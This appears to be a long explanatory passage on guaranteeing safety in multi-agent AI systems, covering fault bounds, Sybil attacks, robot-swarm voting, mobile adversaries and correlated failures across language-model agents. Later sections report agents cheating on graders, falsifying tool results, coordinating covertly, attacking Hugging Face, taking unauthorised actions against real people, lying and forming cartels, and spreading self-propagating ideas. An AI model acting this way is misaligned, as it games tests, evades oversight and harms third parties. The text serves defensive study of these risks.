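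In the warehouse example, a transport vehicle requests a part, a forklift delivers it, the vehicle collects it, and a door may close between requests. A swarm protocol describes these steps for the whole group, and software uses it to derive the program each role must follow. Two forklifts that are out of contact might both answer the same request. Once all the events have reached every machine, the machines apply the same ordering and all ignore the second delivery. Eventual fidelity is the property that the machines end up agreeing on which events count, and that those events form a valid run of the protocol.

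Earlier work proved eventual fidelity only for protocols designed as a whole. Furbach and colleagues proved that it can still hold when protocols are composed. A factory protocol, in which a robot builds a car from the part, shares the transport role with the warehouse protocol. Their method synchronizes the two protocols on the vehicle's steps and lets the other steps happen in any order. The combined protocol still meets their conditions for being well-formed, so the factory's designers can change their protocol without changing the program that controls the warehouse door.

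This is compositional verification of a swarm, but it assumes every machine follows its role. A language model could decide which part to request, for example, while verified code ensures the request comes at a permitted point. The theorem does not cover an adversary who replaces that code.

Verifying such code used to take a lot of human work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic's partner Theorem had earlier used AI to translate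 material from one proof language to another, with a machine checking each translation. Its *lf-lean* reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying by hand. People had to define what counts as a correct translation only once, regardless of the number of translations.

These results strengthen the case for controls outside the agents. The company could now more easily prove that its gateway never lets total spending exceed 1,000.

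### What changes when there are several agents

Even if engineers had a finite model of each agent, checking the agents together would still be harder than checking one. Dantas and colleagues collect the known results, and the table lists them for a requirement of fixed length.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does one agent meet the requirement? | Polynomial time in the size of its model |
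| Do several agents running together meet it? | PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models |
| Can some agents force an outcome if everyone sees everything? | Polynomial time in the size of the joint model |
| Can they force it if each sees only part of the situation but remembers all it has seen? | Undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time on them. The joint model in the third row grows exponentially with the number of agents, so that case is harder than it looks. The last row is the most realistic for language-model agents, since they cannot see one another's reasoning.

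The company can often avoid the last row, which covers questions about all possible strategies, such as whether the honest agents have some strategy that keeps spending under 1,000 whatever the others do. It can ask whether the program they already run does so. That question is about one known program, so it belongs in the second row, with the adversarial agents free to make any move. Checking it requires a finite model of the honest program, which nobody has for a language model.

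Dantas and colleagues found no general compositional framework for systems of several agents. The two studies in their survey that covered such systems each merged the agents into a single machine and verified that machine. Existing tools can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a software-engineering task may need over 100. One person selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant works missing, so the survey may have overlooked some progress. ContrAgent doesn't provide a general compositional framework either, because Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work.

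Requirements are another weak point, because a proof about a mistranslated requirement proves the wrong thing. In one test that the survey cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do much better.

### From estimates to proofs

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
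|---|---|---|
| A small network keeps a pole balanced forever | Proved | An accurate model of the cart and pole |
| Swarm machines end up agreeing on a valid run | Proved | Every machine follows its role and every event arrives |
| A library's test programs never crash with a memory error | Proved | The stated limit on input size |
| No refund exceeds $42 | Enforced | The checker sees every refund |
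| An agent keeps its hard constraints in 95% of sessions | Estimated | Real sessions resemble the tests |
| An agent does not fall for forged invoices | Estimated | Attackers find nothing that the testers missed |

Everything known about what a full-size language model will choose to do is an estimate. A proof would have to establish the claim about M, D and R for a model in actual use, with D broad enough to include the texts an attacker might write. An invariant like the one Hosseini and colleagues found for the pole would be enough. For a purchasing agent, the invariant would be a set of internal states in which the agent never requests a payment to an unlisted supplier, and which no invoice, email or web page could make it leave. AI systems that write long proofs may help find such an invariant, but people would still have to define D and R.

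Such a theorem would give the agent a contract in the classical sense. It would not cover a member whose program an adversary has replaced, but many attacks leave the program unchanged and feed it hostile text. An agent with this proof could read any text in D without breaking the requirement, so the company would not have to count agents deceived by such texts towards f for that requirement.

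## Who counts as a member, and whether adversaries can be bounded in number

Nobody has such a proof for a full-size language model, so the company still has to assume that at most f of its agents are adversarial. A vote among ten agents tolerates three adversaries because ten is more than three times three. The company therefore has to know that there are ten members, and it needs a reason to believe that no more than three are adversarial whenever it relies on the vote.

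Counting members is easy when all ten agents run on the company's own servers, but hard when suppliers' and customers' agents can join over the internet. Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov, in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, point out that many systems designed to survive attacks need an upper bound on the corrupted share of participants, and that attackers with several identities are a problem for any system without a central authority.

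### One owner with many identities

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity, such as a person's computer, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key under which it acts. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities as if they belonged to different entities.

Suppose ten owners are each meant to run one purchasing agent, and one owner is adversarial. The table shows what happens when that owner registers extra identities.

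| Adversary's identities | All identities | Adversarial share | Can the vote tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | Yes |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | Yes |
| 5 | 14 | 36% | No |
| 10 | 19 | 53% | No |

With seven identities, the adversary could also meet the company's requirement of seven approvals by itself.

If a system tolerates a share φ of bad identities and each adversary can present g of them, Douceur estimates that it tolerates only a share φ/g of bad entities. For φ = 1/3 and g = 5, that is about 6.7%. The exact limit is higher, just under 1/11 of entities (about 9.1%), because false identities also increase the total number of identities.

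Douceur then asked how an honest member could detect the duplicates. He made the defender's task easier by assuming that every message arrives within a known time and that nobody can forge a key. Without a trusted authority, a member can test identities itself or accept those that other members vouch for.

A test of whether identities belong to different entities has to require something that one entity could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But an adversary whose machine is 50 times as fast as the slowest honest one can pass as 50 members. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise one slow machine can pass them one after another under any number of names.

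If members accept any newcomer with three vouchers, three adversaries can vouch for an unlimited number of false identities. One adversary with three times the minimum computing power can do the same by first passing the puzzle test under three names. Even a slow adversary can get extra identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. With nine honest members, for example, it can present a different identity to each group of three, giving each identity three honest vouchers.

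Douceur concluded that self-policing works only if all entities have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are bad entities in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

### What can replace a head count

One solution is an authority that gives each owner a single identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that somebody usually has to check uniqueness by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and that the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

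Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so relied on whoever allocated those addresses. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of this protection.

Accounts on public services are weak evidence of who is acting. Anderson reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Several agents can therefore act under the same account, and a single agent can also use more than one.

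The other solution is to make votes proportional to a resource that costs money, such as computing power or staked tokens. An adversary with 30% of the resource still has 30% of the votes after dividing it among 100 identities. The fault bound then applies to the adversary's share of the resource, and it fails if the adversary can buy, rent or steal enough to exceed it.

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to distribute votes among robots. Zakir and colleagues warn that voting by tokens can concentrate power in a few rich robots. Quadratic voting reduces this risk by making ten votes cost 100 tokens, but it brings the Sybil problem back, because ten identities with one vote each would pay only ten tokens in total. Votes can also depend on reputation, but this assumes that a member with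 a good record will keep behaving well, and an adversary can build up a good record first. The paper suggests letting reputation decay, so that old good behaviour counts for less.

### Agents that create agents

Language-model agents can start other agents while they work. Suppose two of the company's ten agents are adversarial, and each starts two helpers that can vote. There are now 14 members, six of them adversarial, and the vote is no longer safe. If the honest agents start helpers too, the adversarial share depends on how fast each side starts them.

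Yang and colleagues therefore treat membership as part of a system's security state, along with its permissions and stored data. They argue that a claim to tolerate a given fraction of bad members is incomplete unless it specifies who counts as a member and how much trust a new agent inherits from its creator. The company could make all helpers share their creator's one vote and spending cap, so that an agent can't gain votes or spend more by creating them. When it removes an agent, it would also have to remove the agent's helpers and cancel any access they had inherited.

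There is little experimental evidence on how well such rules work. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the membership fixed. The other two let agents create new agents to a limited extent, under a single administrator.

### An open swarm that removes its own members

Zakir and colleagues tested changing membership with simulated robots. The swarm started with twelve robots and had to estimate what share of the floor was white, which was 25%. Crude adversaries always reported 0%, while subtle ones reported values about nine percentage points below the swarm's average, just inside the limit that an earlier defence used to detect outliers.

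About every eight minutes, the robots checked one another's recent estimates. An honest robot suspected collusion if three or more estimates were nearly identical, and otherwise looked for estimates far from the average. Adversarial robots instead accused those closest to the average. Removal had three stages:

1. **Proposal:** at least half of the eligible robots, and no fewer than five, had to ask for a vote.
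2. **Voting:** each eligible robot submitted a list of suspects to a program on the robots' shared ledger.
3. **Removal:** the program expelled any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it.

The original robots could vote immediately. Newcomers first had to contribute one or ten valid estimates, depending on the setting. The three experiments included ten one-hour runs for each setting.

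| | Adversaries already present | Attempted takeover | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries among the first twelve | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New robots after each removal | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a newcomer is adversarial | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Newcomers that arrive without a removal | None | At 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | At the same times |

The longer probation generally worked better. When probation lasted one estimate in the takeover experiment, adversarial newcomers soon had votes and used them to expel the original robots, and at the peak they made up the whole swarm. Only the original robots could add entries to the ledger, so expelling them could also stall it and prevent further votes. When probation lasted ten estimates, adversaries still reached 80% of the swarm at one point, but most of them could not yet vote, so the swarm could recover. Their share fell below 33% in the last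 15 minutes, when no new ones arrived.

In the growth experiment, the swarm nearly tripled in size and then shrank as it removed robots. With the longer probation, it ended at almost twice its original size, and the number of subtle adversaries fell almost to zero. When four adversaries were present from the start, subtle adversaries still made up around a third of the swarm, though the swarm's estimate stayed within five percentage points of the truth.

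The swarm also expelled many honest robots, especially when the adversaries were subtle. The white tiles lay in clusters, so honest robots in different places saw different proportions of white and could look like outliers. When their estimates converged, the detection rule treated the nearly identical values as collusion. Twelve robots can tolerate three adversaries in a vote that needs n > 3f, but if the swarm wrongly expels three honest robots, the remaining nine still include the three adversaries and no longer meet the bound.

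Zakir and colleagues also ran the takeover experiment with real robots, starting with eight and never using more than 24. They ran each of four settings once, and the changes in swarm size resembled those in simulation.

The results do not establish a worst-case guarantee. The experimenters controlled how fast robots arrived, and they credit this limit with preventing Sybil attacks. A truly open swarm would need some way to enforce that limit. The adversaries followed fixed scripts. An adversary that knew the rules could send ten honest estimates, gain a vote and only then accuse honest robots. Zakir and colleagues suggest that judging a robot's whole history would help against delayed attacks, but they tested a version that examined only recent estimates. They also expect secrecy about each robot's detection method to hinder attackers, whereas worst-case membership assumes that the adversary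 knows the honest members' program.

### Honest members that adversaries turn

Careful admission cannot guarantee that members remain honest, because an attacker may take over an agent later, or one agent may pass harmful instructions to another. Anderson traces research on this kind of spread back to at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied self-perpetuating prompt injections. Yang and colleagues still cite that study as evidence that malicious influence can spread between agents, although newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

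In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can persuade one another to adopt an idea and pass it on. They used a simple evolutionary search to find messages that spread well. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one started with the idea in its instructions. In the other, agents met in pairs, and after each meeting they lost their conversation history but kept their files.

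Some ideas spread in both settings, but Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones. Newer and more capable models tended to resist better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the paired meetings, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even after the search looked for messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea.

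Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to spread them, but no evidence that any spread very successfully.

A fault bound would have to account for how an idea spreads between agents. In one set of paired meetings, agents that had stored the idea in their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, while those that had stored it in another file did so 17% of the time. Most were in the first group, so the average was about 50%. At that rate, an idea spreads if each agent that adopts it meets more than two others. If one of the company's agents adopted a harmful idea and every agent that had it met one new colleague an hour, there would be 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 such agents after three hours. A vote among ten agents would then be close to failing or have already failed.

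Agents that had adopted a harmful idea also often discussed converting or "purging" the others. If members can vote one another out, as in the robot swarm, such agents could vote out the honest ones.

This kind of influence is harder to measure outside experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that the agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

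The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues are good evidence that a warning is worth adding, but they do not provide a value for f. A determined attacker could search harder for messages that work, and both models and defences change.

### A bound that applies to each period

If an adversary keeps compromising members and nobody restores them, the number of compromised members will eventually exceed any fixed bound. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) shows that a network can survive even if the adversary controls each machine at some point, provided that it controls only a limited fraction of them at once.

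In one model, the adversary has t pebbles. At the start of each round, it can place them on any t machines, which it then controls completely. When it lifts a pebble, the machine restarts with a clean program from read-only memory and new random numbers. The adversary decides which machines to give up, so the proof does not depend on detecting any particular compromised machine.

Secrets are the difficult part, because the adversary still knows what it read on a machine after the machine is restarted. Suppose three members share the secret 7 so that any two of them can recover it. A dealer chooses the line y = 7 + 2x and gives members 1, 2 and 3 the points (1, 9), (2, 11) and (3, 13). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. An adversary that controls member 1 today and member 2 tomorrow would therefore learn the secret without controlling two members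 at once.

To prevent this, the members regularly change their shares. They jointly generate a random line through zero, such as y = 5x, without revealing it to anyone, and add its values to the old shares. The new shares are 14, 21 and 28, which lie on a line that still crosses the axis at 7. If the adversary combines the old 9 from member 1 with the new 21 from member 2, it gets −3. Honest members must also erase their old shares, or the adversary could collect those later. The actual method uses more elaborate shares and arithmetic with remainders, so that too few shares reveal nothing.

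Ostrovsky and Yung assume that recovery keeps pace with infection and that the hardware that restarts a machine is trustworthy. To support this, they cite a study in which the number of infected machines grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the network. The study makes a stable fraction plausible, but does not show that the fraction is small enough for their proof to apply.

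The company could apply the same idea by restoring each agent from a clean copy every 24 hours. The number of bad agents at any moment would then be at most the number turned in the past 24 hours, so f = 3 would mean that an attacker cannot turn more than three agents in any 24-hour period.

But a clean copy of the program is not enough if the agent then reads its old notes. In the paired meetings, harmful ideas survived in files after the conversation history was gone. The company would have to erase or check these files too, at the risk of losing useful records. It would also have to block the message that made the agent adversarial, since that message might do the same to the restored copy.

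### Members that deviate when it pays

Some members break the rules only to benefit themselves. Suppose ten firms each contribute one agent to a purchasing group, and each firm pays for the invoice checks its agent runs. A firm can save money by having its agent approve invoices unchecked and rely on the others. If all ten do this, a forged invoice gets through, although nobody wanted to harm the group. Counting all ten agents as Byzantine would make f equal to ten, and no vote could be safe.

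Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a model for services that several organisations run together, in which members are Byzantine, altruistic or rational. Altruistic members follow the protocol even against their own interest, while rational members deviate when they gain by it. The designer still has to bound the number of Byzantine members, but can deal with rational ones by making it in their interest to follow the protocol. Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *BAR Games*, study protocols that give rational members this incentive and guarantee safety and liveness to every non-Byzantine member.

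*Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) applies the model to blockchains. The designer first defines what rational users want, then proves that none of them can gain by deviating alone.

For the purchasing group, suppose a randomly chosen colleague audits one check in ten, and an owner who skipped that check pays a fine of 30. Skipping saves 2 but brings an average fine of 3, so the owner loses by it. But owners could agree not to report one another. If k owners collude, the auditor is outside their group with probability (10 − k)/9, and the average fine falls to 3 × (10 − k)/9. With four colluding owners this equals the saving of 2, so skipping becomes profitable only when at least five collude and the average fine drops to about 1.67 or less.

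Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed computing meets game theory*, call an arrangement k-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to k can gain when the whole coalition defects. The auditing rule is 4-resilient but not 5-resilient against this kind of cheating. They proved that k-resilient arrangements exist for sharing secrets and for computing jointly on private inputs, provided that members prefer to learn the result. They also extended their results to groups in which up to t members have "unexpected" utilities, meaning aims other than those the designer assumed. In the auditing example, one such member that never reports anybody reduces the largest coalition the rule can withstand from four to three.

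These arguments depend on knowing what members want. A bribe larger than the fine would defeat the auditing rule. A change in training may also change how AI agents behave. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Anthropic's Claude lied and formed illegal cartels after training partly intended to help it resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of a later model, and the behaviour disappeared. A company that relies on rational behaviour would therefore have to test for it again with each new model.

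### Evidence for a stated bound

As Frank and colleagues complained, a theorem assumes a value for f, the maximum number of adversarial members. That value has to be justified with evidence from the deployment itself, and the kind of evidence needed depends on the assumption.

| Assumption | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| There are ten members | Somebody has checked who owns each agent, and testers have tried and failed to register duplicates | Ten separate accounts or keys |
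| New agents do not add votes | Tests in which agents create helpers and try to vote with them | A count made at the start |
| Adversaries hold less than a third of the stake | Known owners, and an estimate of what it would cost to buy or borrow more | Many small holdings |
| Attackers turn at most three agents a day | Repeated attacks by skilled testers, and measured recovery times | A low average number of past incidents |
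| Cheating does not pay | Known costs, audit rates and fines, with a calculation for coalitions | Good behaviour when there was little to gain |

An average number of incidents is not enough because an attacker who finds four ways into the system can save them and use them all on the same day. Tests by skilled attackers are more informative. If testers attack the system on 30 separate days and never turn more than three agents, the company can be 95% confident that attacks like theirs would turn more than three on fewer than about 10% of days, but a better attacker might do so every time. The estimate also assumes that the test days are independent and that the agents, their tools and their instructions stay the same.

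The company should also allow for losing honest agents to breakdowns or false accusations. With ten agents and f = 3, losing even one honest agent breaks the bound, which requires more than nine members. If the evidence supports f = 2, the vote needs more than six members, so the company can lose three honest agents and still have enough with seven.

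## Whether agents fail independently

Keeping a few honest agents in reserve helps only if agents go wrong a few at a time. If all ten purchasing agents run on the same language model, whatever misleads one may mislead the rest. Many combined guarantees are calculated by multiplying the reliabilities of the parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently.

### When multiplying is valid

Suppose an order passes through four agents in turn, and each handles 90% of orders correctly. If the agents fail independently, about 66% of orders (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656) should get through without a mistake. Independence means that knowing how some of the agents did on an order doesn't help predict how the others did. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the original framework for Agent Behavioral Contracts relies on an independence condition of this kind but never tests it.

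Without independence, only limits remain. Each agent fails on 10% of orders. If no two agents ever fail on the same order, their failures spoil 40% of orders and 60% get through. If they all fail on the same orders, 90% get through. For m agents with success probabilities p₁ to p_m, the general rule is:

*max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m).*

| Each of four agents succeeds on | Guaranteed floor | Product | Ceiling |
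|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of orders | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 75% of orders | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

In the second row, each of the four agents fails on a quarter of orders, so if no two fail on the same order, every order has a failure. The floor is zero whenever the average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m, which often makes it useless.

In a chain like this, failures that coincide spoil fewer orders than separate failures would. The product of the agents' success rates therefore usually underestimates the chain's success rate when agents share weaknesses. It overestimates it only if the agents tend to fail on different orders.

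### Why redundancy suffers most

Wrongly assuming that agents fail independently is dangerous when a company adds agents to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of forged invoices. If they fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of forged invoices get past both. Now suppose that in 90% of the cases where at least one reviewer misses a forgery, both do. If x is the share of forged invoices that both miss, the share that at least one misses is 0.10 − x, so x = 0.9 × (0.10 − x), which gives x ≈ 4.7%.

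Out of 10,000 forged invoices, one reviewer would miss 500. The company expects the second reviewer to cut that to 25, but about 474 still get through.

A vote has the same weakness. The vote among ten agents tolerates three bad ones, so it becomes unsafe when four or more go wrong at once. If each agent goes wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is unsafe about 0.1% of the time. If all ten always go wrong together, it is unsafe 5% of the time. In the worst case, failures always come in groups of exactly four, and the vote is unsafe 12.5% of the time.

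### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

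Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked their results against a reference program's, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of tests. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would fail on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

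The programmers made the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so attending the same university does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make mistakes there.

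Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, they rejected independence only for one small program and allowed that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts.

The question matters in practice again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, there is even less reason to expect different mistakes than there was with 27 students.

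### Two copies of one language model

In August 2026 Bhardwaj and colleagues reported a similar experiment with language-model agents. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis. The main experiment had 18,000 missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist. In each mission one agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had kept the hard constraints in its contract.

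The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a mid-sized model. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or Gemma 3 from a different vendor. There were 6,000 missions for each pairing. In the table, overlap is the number of missions that both agents failed divided by the number that at least one agent failed.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Overlap |
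|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

Two copies of one model failed together two and a half times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Changing the model reduced the overlap, but it remained high.

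The overlap column makes a second vendor look misleadingly bad because the smaller model in the middle row is weaker. That model failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers its overlap with the first agent even if the two share the same blind spots. An odds ratio avoids this problem. With two copies of one model, the odds that the second agent failed were 784 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. The ratio was 131 for a different model from the same vendor and 107 for a different vendor. The drop from 784 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 131 and 107 could be.

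Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would fall at both steps, so they report the second step as a null result. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the data. On the measure they had registered, dependence also fell significantly between the same model and a different vendor's model.

Some of the 90% may come from the handoff, because bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. Two smaller experiments gave every agent the mission directly, without a handoff, and copies of one model still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one, two of the three workers always ran Mistral Small while the third worker's model changed. The failure overlap between the two Mistral workers stayed between 83% and 85%, as expected if changing the model caused the differences elsewhere. Since reviewers usually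 work separately, that range is a better guide than 90% to what a second reviewer adds.

These figures still may not apply to reviewers that miss only 5%. The agents here failed on more than a third of missions, and the missions came from only six task generators, so a few kinds of task that a model nearly always gets wrong could account for much of the overlap. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first, at least one agent failed on 113 of 1,901 missions, and both failed on 33 of those, an overlap of 29%. But the second agent failed every time Grok did, perhaps because of the handoff. The study also can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

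### A floor that does not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a way to certify a group without assuming anything about how its agents' failures are related. Their method is to measure how often small sets of agents succeed together, then calculate the worst overall result that those measurements allow.

Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions. These rates alone don't guarantee that all three ever succeed on the same mission. Now suppose tests also show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of missions. The missions on which the first and second agents both succeed, and those on which the first and third both succeed, all lie within the 60% on which the first succeeds. These two sets must therefore overlap, so all three agents succeed together on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of missions.

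The full method does this for more agents and allows for sampling error:

1. Run the agents on the same missions and record which ones succeed. With four agents, each mission has one of 16 possible patterns.
2. Calculate how often each agent succeeds (four figures) and how often each pair does (six figures). Adding the four sets of three gives 14 figures.
3. Put a confidence interval around each figure, wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability.
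4. Have a computer search every assignment of probabilities to the 16 patterns that fits all the intervals, and find the one in which all four agents succeed least often. That value is the certified floor.

If the intervals are correct, the true probabilities are among those searched, so the true success rate can't be below the floor. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to 717 missions with four copies of one model. The floor was 24.55% with ten figures and 41.16% with all 14. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of missions.

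Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence, a more obvious approach, can fail badly. In a simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues built a case that matched such a model on every individual and pairwise success rate but had a lower overall success rate. The model's lower limit on the overall rate should have held 95% of the time, but it held in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. The new method's lower limit held in every trial.

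A company that has run all four agents together can count the successes. Here it could claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least about 50%, which is better than 0.4116. The certificate is useful when the company has tested only smaller sets. It concerns whether all the agents succeed, and failures do no extra harm to that result by coinciding. But the same search could also find the highest probability that two reviewers both fail or that four voters go wrong.

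The computation doubles with each extra agent, so it is easy for ten agents but infeasible for fifty. The certificate is also no longer valid if the company changes a model, the mix of tasks or how the agents are connected.

Companies tend to watch results as they come in and stop testing when the numbers look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. The paper's second certificate handles this case with a series of bets. The company starts with a stake of 1, bets before each mission that the group's success rate is above some target, and certifies the group if the stake ever reaches 20. If the chance of success on each mission, given the earlier results, never exceeds the target, the stake reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however the agents' failures are related. In simulations the error rate was at most 4.71%.

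Like the estimates for single agents, neither certificate holds against an attacker.

### Whether a different vendor helps

The null result for vendors rests on one model from each. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models give the same wrong answer. In its largest set, of 349 models, being from the same company was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher rate of agreement, and in a set of 71 models the difference was 2.2 points. So vendors seem to matter a little on average, and an experiment with a single pair could easily miss an effect of that size.

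The same paper found that more accurate models share more errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors across companies. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, which complicates the result. The paper suggests that models from different companies resemble one another because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterwards.

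Using models from three vendors may therefore provide less independence than it appears to. These tests cover only ordinary mistakes, so they do not show whether a hostile message written for one model also works on another.

### Agents that were meant to run separately

Shared weaknesses make agents fail together even if they never communicate. In two incidents in 2026, agents also coordinated although their runs were supposed to be separate.

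The first case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, each meant to be isolated, and had switched off some safeguards against cyberattacks. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the required way.

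Roughly 1,200 agents found one another through the shared package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Treating each run as an independent trial would have been wrong, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

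The 1,200 were a small part of all the agents launched, so copies of a model did not all do the same thing. But the copies behaved alike once they were in the same situation. Of the 533 that were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined in.

The cause is less clear. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on training agents to work under an orchestrator, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training. No one has separated the influence of other agents from a tendency that every copy already had. Wijk and colleagues also concentrated on one week and had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. Agents had falsified tool results in at least 7% of the transcripts, though every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test.

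The behaviour began before that week. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication through the package service to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board, and staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

The second incident was smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters for cyber misuse off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

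The institute found no resulting harm outside the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The institute could not say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and described its findings to date as mixed.

Both incidents happened under permissive conditions and are weak evidence of how often such coordination occurs in ordinary use. They do show that separate sandboxes or separate runs are not enough to make agents independent if the agents can all write to something the others read.

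Copies of the same model can also respond differently to an opportunity to cheat. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in *Import AI 472* in which 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One copy found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method spread through a shared library. Nine agents used it readily and five more used it after hesitating, but 24 refused and reported it or protested. The other 62 never noticed it. The copies may have acted differently because each had met different messages and problems by then.

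### Counting models instead of agents

Shared weaknesses undermine the argument that at most f members are bad. They do not contradict the theorems about voting, which do not require faults to be independent.

If a forged invoice fools one copy of a model, an adversary can send it to every copy. DeepMind's whistleblowers suggest that some copies might resist, but a guarantee can rely on that only if someone has shown how many will. The cautious assumption is that a successful attack on a model compromises every agent that runs on it.

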